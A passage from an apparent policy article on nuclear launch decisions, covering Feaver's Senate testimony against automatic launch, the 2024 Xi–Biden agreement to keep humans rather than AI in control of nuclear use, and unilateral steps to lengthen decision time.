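Keeping people in charge of the decision to launch has drawn more agreement. Feaver told the senators that fully automatic launch had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought it extremely foolish. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is valuable, but it doesn't give people more time to decide.

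Some measures that would give leaders more time do not need a treaty. Either government could protect its command system, move its submarines back or lower its alert part of the time without waiting for the other. Nobody outside a government would know if it had already adopted Podvig's plan.
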